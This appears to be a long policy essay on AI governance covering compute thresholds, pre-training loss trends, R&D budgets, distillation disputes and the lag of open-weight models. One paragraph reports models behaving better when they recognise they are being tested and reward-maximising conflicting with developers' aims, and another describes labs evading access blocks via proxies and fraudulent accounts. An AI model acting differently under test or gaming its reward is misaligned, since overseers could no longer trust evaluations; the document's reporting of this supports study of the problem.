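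These ratings are one researcher's judgment, and a second rater checked only seven of the mechanisms. They also assume that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari considers 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an unskilled user, but none adequate against a government that runs the model on its own computers, and only three of any help in that case.

A rule that used the amount of inference to identify dangerous work would go out of date in the same way as a training threshold. Epoch AI found that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. A limit set in tokens would have needed to fall almost ninefold in those eight months to keep covering the same level of performance.

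Monitoring inference also intrudes on far more people than monitoring training. A few companies carry out large training runs, while anyone might ask a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem. Ansari compares checking individual requests to communications surveillance, and says it is unclear how much of this checking privacy law allows. Jurisdiction is a problem too, because a user in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which answers it from a data centre in a third.

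Even cooperative providers build the same safeguard differently. Amazon sells an output filter that customers configure themselves, OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers have to call separately, and Anthropic applies its own rules on its servers. A law that required "output filtering" would produce different protection at each company.

Most of these measures do not work for open-weight models. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no provider can count the tokens, check the user's identity or suspend the account. Ansari's fallback is to govern the chips, which is difficult when the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

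## The 2025 view that pre-training had stopped paying off

In early 2025, some governance researchers argued from the success of reasoning models that pre-training might no longer bring worthwhile gains, and that laws built around large training runs were therefore going out of date. This argument replaced an old technical assumption with a new one, which itself needed correcting within two years. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures showing that their pre-trained models had started to improve quickly again.

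### The case for a slowdown

According to press reports that Caputo cites, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with the models from their latest large pre-training runs. Some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of data. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used about 15 trillion.

Those numbers left a lot of room for larger training runs. A developer who used 20 times as much text would normally also use about 20 times as many parameters, and so about 400 times as much compute. For a successor to Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With training compute growing 4.6-fold a year, the largest runs would reach that level in about four years. Caputo noticed the mismatch, remarking that companies were apparently already running into trouble.

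GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the reports. It scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. That was about nine points above GPT-4o and higher than any earlier non-reasoning model. But o1 had scored 142.7 two months before, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. Pre-training a larger model had improved performance, but reasoning training had brought smaller models to higher scores with much less compute.

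The longer trend supported the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

This is good evidence that something other than pre-training was driving progress, but weak evidence that pre-training had stopped improving models. Epoch AI's list of record-setting non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5, so the slower trend covers nothing after February 2025. Reasoning models also start from pre-trained ones, and some of their 14 points a year may come from better pre-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the split between the two groups is not clean, because developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the same time. On one benchmark, WeirdML V2, progress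 did not speed up. Models there get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task.

The acceleration also reached companies at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that the 2024 change was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which set most of the records at the time. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

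Caputo hedged the main claim of a February 2025 essay, writing that pre-training "may be hitting a wall", citing people who disagreed, and devoting much of the argument to what would follow if pre-training stopped driving progress. When discussing the EU's AI Act, however, Caputo dropped the condition and described problems that had already emerged from "the decline of the pretraining paradigm". In an essay on inference scaling published the same month, Ord also explored a shift away from ever-larger pre-training runs.

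Three claims in this debate were easy to confuse: that recent gains had come mostly from sources other than pre-training, that larger pre-training runs no longer helped much, and that they would not help much in the future.

### What pre-training loss measures

It became possible to check these claims more directly in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pre-training loss is the prediction error that scaling laws describe.

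Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct token)

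If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the average. At 10% it adds 2.3, and at 100% it adds nothing. OpenAI calls this average log-perplexity. GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By Raschka's formula, that means GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%.

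A lower loss need not make a model proportionally more useful. Loss is averaged over every token, including many that hardly matter, while success on a hard task may depend on getting a few steps right. But Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the model's developers think small improvements in loss can produce disproportionately large changes in behaviour. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

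Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses OpenAI's losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

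Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have matching losses, which fits the common assumption that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o.

### The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Two days after Pachocki's post, the evaluation group METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It used the losses of 13 OpenAI base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

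Cotra and colleagues plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws alone would not predict this acceleration, because each further tenfold increase in compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before.

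The same record supports much of the 2025 view. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. But GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, so a larger pre-training run still improved prediction. The lack of improvement in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 therefore reflects both which base models OpenAI managed to build and chose to release, and how much pre-training could achieve.

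The sevenfold figure is uncertain. METR's range was roughly 4 to 10, according to 机器之心, and the ECI did not speed up to match. The test set is small, and Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubted that it was. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token covers more text, loss per token can rise even when the model is no worse, so without a correction the chart could understate progress between the two models.

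Using OpenAI's own code raises a further problem, because a developer who adds more code to the training data may lower this loss without improving predictions of other text. Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less than this implies. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared loss and ECI scores in open-weight reasoning models and got similar results with code, web text and miscellaneous training data.

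On 4 December 2026 a second company, Anthropic, published the losses of its models since Claude 1 (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units.

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, then stayed there through three versions of Claude Sonnet until February 2025. That flat period coincides with the reports of disappointing training runs. By April 2026 the loss was 0.250, and an internal model reached 0.225 in November. The loss fell about two and a half times as fast from April to November as it had between March 2023 and February 2025. Without the unreleased models, the fall since April is about half as large. Anthropic's figures support the finding that pre-training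 is improving again, but not a sevenfold jump.

### Better methods or more compute

The forecast that pre-training would stay stalled was wrong, but that alone does not restore the premise behind compute thresholds. A FLOP count measures added compute but not better algorithms, so it matters whether loss fell because of more compute or better algorithms.

OpenAI's chart cannot settle this because it plots loss against date. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

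Outsiders have suggested that both causes contributed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pre-training, fixed the problem around March 2026, and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It then had spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. If so, the break in METR's chart is mostly a delayed catch-up, and the slope after it may not last. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim to have established it.

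A METR employee, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. AI systems may have produced some of those gains. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex contributed to the company's insights about pre-training.

The evidence for better methods is much stronger at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less. Kaplan explained that algorithmic progress had become the dominant factor, so total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's ability than loss is. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶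 FLOP in a single run. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it has campaigned since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. It also has the exact figures, which outsiders have to estimate. If McCandlish is right, some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below the compute thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both legislatures meant for frontier models.

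Experiments on small models suggest that such gains come more from better data than from better training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the oldest data to the newest was worth as much as 12 times more compute, while switching recipes was worth 3.7 times. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss is not comparable when the training data changes.

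The result weakens the argument that pre-training had stopped paying off because data was running short. Developers could improve their text by selecting and filtering it better, so the number of tokens left on the internet was a poor guide to how far pre-training could go. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and commercial developers may have seen different results.

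The contributions of methods and compute are also hard to separate in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes techniques whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In an invented example, a technique saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If a company adopts the technique while scaling up, there is no single correct way to divide the resulting improvement between the technique and the added compute.

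Caputo's warning about fixed compute thresholds has therefore proved more accurate than the forecast about pre-training on which it was based. The thresholds became less reliable, partly because developers found better ways to do pre-training when its gains seemed to be running out.

### Loss as a basis for limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's pre-training losses to argue that companies should use loss to coordinate a slowdown. Each company would commit not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over counting FLOP because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

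Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit. A cap of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Ivanov estimated that ECI scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35 to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they do, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into post-training.

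Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they finish a training run, because customers never use the base model directly. Kaplan also worried that a cap would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, where a badly designed reward can train a model to maximise its score even when that conflicts with what its developers want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger base models misbehaved less. But the strongest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so the result may be partly due to models behaving better when they recognise a test.

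## Training cost as a barrier to entry, and distillation

The case for overseeing only a handful of developers depends on training costs keeping everyone else out. One premise is that a single enormous training run is the main cost of a frontier model. The case is strongest if catching up costs about as much as the leaders spent.

Pilz and colleagues already allowed for better hardware and algorithms, which make each capability cheaper over time. But their model includes only what a developer spends on training compute, and it matters a great deal which part of that spending a follower can avoid.

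### Where the compute money goes

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, define a final training run as the one that produces a released model, including its post-training. Before the final run, a developer experiments at several scales, uses other models to generate training data, and trains models it never releases.

The best-documented frontier budget is OpenAI's for 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed that the real research spending was twice as high, at $2 billion. Together with training, that makes about $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

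It then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. All of OpenAI's final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of its spending on R&D compute and 7% of its total compute spending. The press reports relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

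The table compares OpenAI with MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI took Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports and considers them somewhat speculative. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

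| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under a third of $8.9 billion | Unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

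The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai cover slightly different periods from their other figures. All the shares are shares of spending. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

None of these accounts separates experiments from data generation, and there is no public estimate of the final-run share at a frontier developer in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how developers allocate their compute.

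The early premise therefore understated the cost of leading, because a leader also has to pay for failed experiments. It also overstated the cost of following, since a company that knew in advance which methods worked could skip the experiments and pay only for the final run. For OpenAI, that would have meant spending about $500 million instead of $5 billion.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the model from which it later built R1. In the accompanying technical report, DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

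An outsider can check whether this is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that is 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed it achieves in practice. DeepSeek used H800 chips and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Finishing pre-training in 2.664 million chip-hours required a utilisation of about 23%. That is within the usual range for pre-training, so DeepSeek's figure is believable for what it covers.

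DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. If final training runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the R&D compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

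When R1 came out in January 2025, many commentators missed these exclusions and took $5.6 million as its full cost, which they compared with the billions that American companies were spending each year. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January, a week after the release.

A fair comparison would have been with another final training run. Amodei wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, the fourfold yearly gain in efficiency that Amodei assumed would bring the cost of a similar model down to about $7.5 million after one year. V3 was cheap, but its cost was not far from that trend.

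### Two ways to distil a model

Distillation can reduce a follower's costs further by letting it learn from a finished model. The older method is to train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the". The teacher might give "mat" a probability of 60%, "floor" 20% and "sofa" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The student learns to reproduce the whole list by reducing this quantity at each position in the text:

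loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × ln(student's probability for that token)

The sum runs over every token that could come next. Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, but assigns a probability of 100% to the token that actually came next and zero to the others. A distilled student also learns that "floor" and "sofa" were reasonable next tokens, so it gets more information from each sentence.

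Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. It kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Developers often distill their own models because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained two Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth.

A competitor usually can't train a student model to match a closed teacher model's full output probabilities, because commercial interfaces return text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. But it can send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers, and fine-tune the student to produce the good ones. Answers that show the teacher's working are especially useful, and OpenAI gave competition as one reason for hiding o1's raw reasoning from users.

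The *DeepSeek-R1* paper compares this second method with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers started with two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. They trained one by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on the roughly 800,000 examples they had prepared for R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
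|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME, higher than the much larger model trained by reinforcement learning alone. This is probably because a small model rarely solves hard problems, so reinforcement learning produces few correct solutions to reward, while distillation trains the small model on a teacher model's solutions that it would not have found itself.

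The experiment tested only one reinforcement learning recipe, on tasks with answers that are easy to check. The distilled models also scored below R1's 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing level of ability might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Whose compute counts

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model looks very cheap if a regulator counts only the last stage of its training. The estimates below assume that Alibaba trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens and that each of the 800,000 examples was 5,000 tokens long.

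| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's pre-training of the base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek's training of R1, the teacher | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the examples with R1 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning the student on them once | 8 × 10²⁰ |

Fine-tuning took less than a four-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. DeepSeek could make a strong small model with so little compute because Alibaba had already pre-trained the base model and DeepSeek had already trained the teacher model.

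According to Epoch AI, most policies count only the compute used to train the student. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute a teacher uses to generate synthetic training data. In this case, that adds about 0.01% to the total, but the student benefits mainly from the compute used to train the teacher.

Counting the teacher's training compute as well would create other problems. GPT-4 is probably above the EU threshold, so any general-purpose model that learned from it would be too, however weak it was. The student model's developer could not calculate the total with confidence, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. The same training run would also count again for every student.

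*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a way around compute thresholds. It treats distillation as one kind of model reuse, along with two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation. Neither President Biden's executive order nor the AI Act made clear whether reuse counted when the teacher was itself below the threshold. A developer could therefore train a teacher just below the threshold and use it to produce an equally good or better student that would have exceeded the threshold if trained from scratch.

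Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume reuse cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A regulator applying the full factor would treat the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind the distilled Qwen model as 3.5 × 10²⁵, well above the EU threshold. Regulators could do this without the teacher's records. But ten is the top of the range, and a fixed factor would treat a student of GPT-4 the same as a student of a much weaker model. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

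Their separate rule for fine-tuning would not cover this kind of distillation. They suggest that the United States count fine-tuning once it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, and the fine-tuning in the Qwen example used about 0.02%.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to free-ride on the abilities of American models. Later that month Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories.

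Data on this scale is cheap. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $390,000 in total. MiniMax spent more than 300 times as much on R&D compute in about a year. Even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are nearly a fifth as many as the 800,000 examples it used for its own distilled models, though the value of an exchange depends on the question asked.

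The dispute grew after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in the summer. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

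The agencies said the companies avoided blocks on Chinese users by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that hid who was asking, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When one route was blocked, software switched to another.

Some details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7, which came out that February, GPT-5, which came out in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. DeepSeek may have used these three for later versions of its models, but they cannot explain how good the original R1 was.

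The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek probably paid little for that data. The larger omissions are the cost of DeepSeek's own research and, if the accusation is right, what American companies had spent building the teacher models.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It said that V3's pre-training data came from web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such material. This reply doesn't address what the company did after V3's pre-training. After the advisory, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation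 attacks*).

The advisory imposed no penalties. The agencies recommended that American companies monitor accounts for unusual patterns, such as heavy use from the first day, and share what they find with each other and with cloud providers. They also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could harm ordinary customers suspected by mistake, who wouldn't know their answers had been changed, since the method only works if the recipient doesn't notice. Martindale adds that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but will find it much harder to stop someone from buying other people's conversations with a model.

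### How much of the catching-up distillation explains

The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They did not measure how much worse the resulting models would have been without the data, and EconoTimes notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how important distillation is to China's AI sector as a whole.

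Denain and Wu looked for evidence in company budgets. A follower that can copy what works should need fewer experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its R&D compute. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, which fits this prediction, as does the large number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company. But Z.ai, which the agencies also accused, spent only 12.3% on final runs, close to OpenAI's 9.6%.

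The MiniMax result is also weaker than it looks. About 40% of the company's final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, and distilling text from Claude would not have made a video model much cheaper. Denain and Wu could only place that model's cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall to around 12% of MiniMax's total spending, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models, which Denain and Wu could not separate out. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

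The amount of text suggests that distillation mostly helped with post-training. On the assumption above, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. That is too little to pre-train a competitive model, but DeepSeek's own experiment showed that it is plenty for teaching an existing model to reason or write code.

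Followers can also save money in other ways. They can read published research, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. They also invent their own methods. Epoch AI points to DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism and the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1. A company short of compute has good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a leader may not want to risk a much larger training run on them. However, leaders can run more experiments to find out which ideas still work at scale.

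Even a model's claim to be Claude is weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often claimed to be Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. A developer could find out whether distillation was the cause in its own model by training it twice, with and without the distilled data. No company accused of distillation has published such a test.

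### Who pays for the teacher

Distillation can help followers, but it requires a teacher model, so someone still has to pay for the first model with a new ability. That cost is rising quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

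A student model can surpass its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos note that reuse can produce a model better than the one it started from, and a follower can add its own reinforcement learning after distillation. The follower then has to pay for frontier experiments like everyone else, but it starts from a much better position than if it had done all the earlier work itself.

Distillation could still weaken the barrier indirectly, if cheap copies took so many customers that leading companies could no longer pay for new models. That had not happened by late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had committed about $800 billion to compute, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Nicolas argues that any given level of AI ability will become a cheap commodity, but a company can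 still profit by staying ahead.

Training cost is now more of a barrier to being first than to following close behind. Overseeing a few rich companies can still cover most of the places where a new dangerous ability is likely to appear, but it gives less assurance about who will have that ability a year later. Distillation shortens the time that Pilz and colleagues hoped governments would have to prepare. A leading company can slow distillation by keeping its model off the market, because competitors must be able to query a model to distill it, but the company then gives up revenue that would help pay for its next model.

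## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published the weights of many of their models, so abilities that first appeared in closed American models have become available to anyone with enough chips. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. By 2026 most estimates of the lag were between three and ten months.

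### Expectations in 2023

Pilz and colleagues used the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer gaining a dangerous capability and others being able to reproduce it. During this period, companies could share what they had found and governments could strengthen defences. How much harm this prevented would depend on how long the period lasted.

Seger and colleagues relied on the same interval when they warned that some models "will be too dangerous to open-source, at least initially". A developer could publish the weights later, once society had better defences. This assumes that the developer controls when a model that capable becomes openly available. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model four months after the first developer decides to wait, society has had four months to improve its defences.

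Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly reproduce or beat a newly announced result "within 1-2 years of the initial release". Their examples included OpenFold, which took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They also listed DeepMind's Gopher, which followed OpenAI's GPT-3 after about seven months. Gopher was closed, so a rich competitor needed seven months to catch up and the public had to wait longer. Even so, the example showed that a lead could last well under a year.

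By June 2024 there were signs that open models might catch up. *PRISM* (2024), a paper on the safety of open models, compared scores for nearly 100 models released over the previous year. It reports that open models improved by 0.485 points a day and closed ones by 0.347, though the difference was not statistically significant.

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

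### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind the frontier. It has since measured the lag with the ECI, its combined scale of capability. In October 2025 it reported that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, and in May 2026 it reported a lag of four months for the year so far. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months.

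Governments have made their own estimates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

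The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another combined scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Published | Measured by | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | General capability | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months, or 7 points |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
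| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

On the ECI, the lag narrowed sharply, was shortest between mid-2024 and early 2025, and then widened somewhat. DeepSeek-V2 became the first open model to match GPT-4 in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. That July, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five weeks after Sonnet's release, and open models stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview about four months after o1-preview's release and scored three points below o1, according to Epoch AI.

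Some of the apparent drop from a year to 3.5 months comes from a change of method, since the October 2025 average covers much of the same period as the 2024 estimate. Stewart describes the later increase to four months as a slight widening, and four months is within the 3.5-month estimate's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

The Artificial Analysis index shows a different trend. On that index, the lag was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind, and had shrunk to 3.4 months by June 2026. On the ECI, however, V3 was only three and a half months behind, since it scored higher than any closed model released before 12 September 2024. A model's measured lag can therefore vary by months depending on which tests go into the index.

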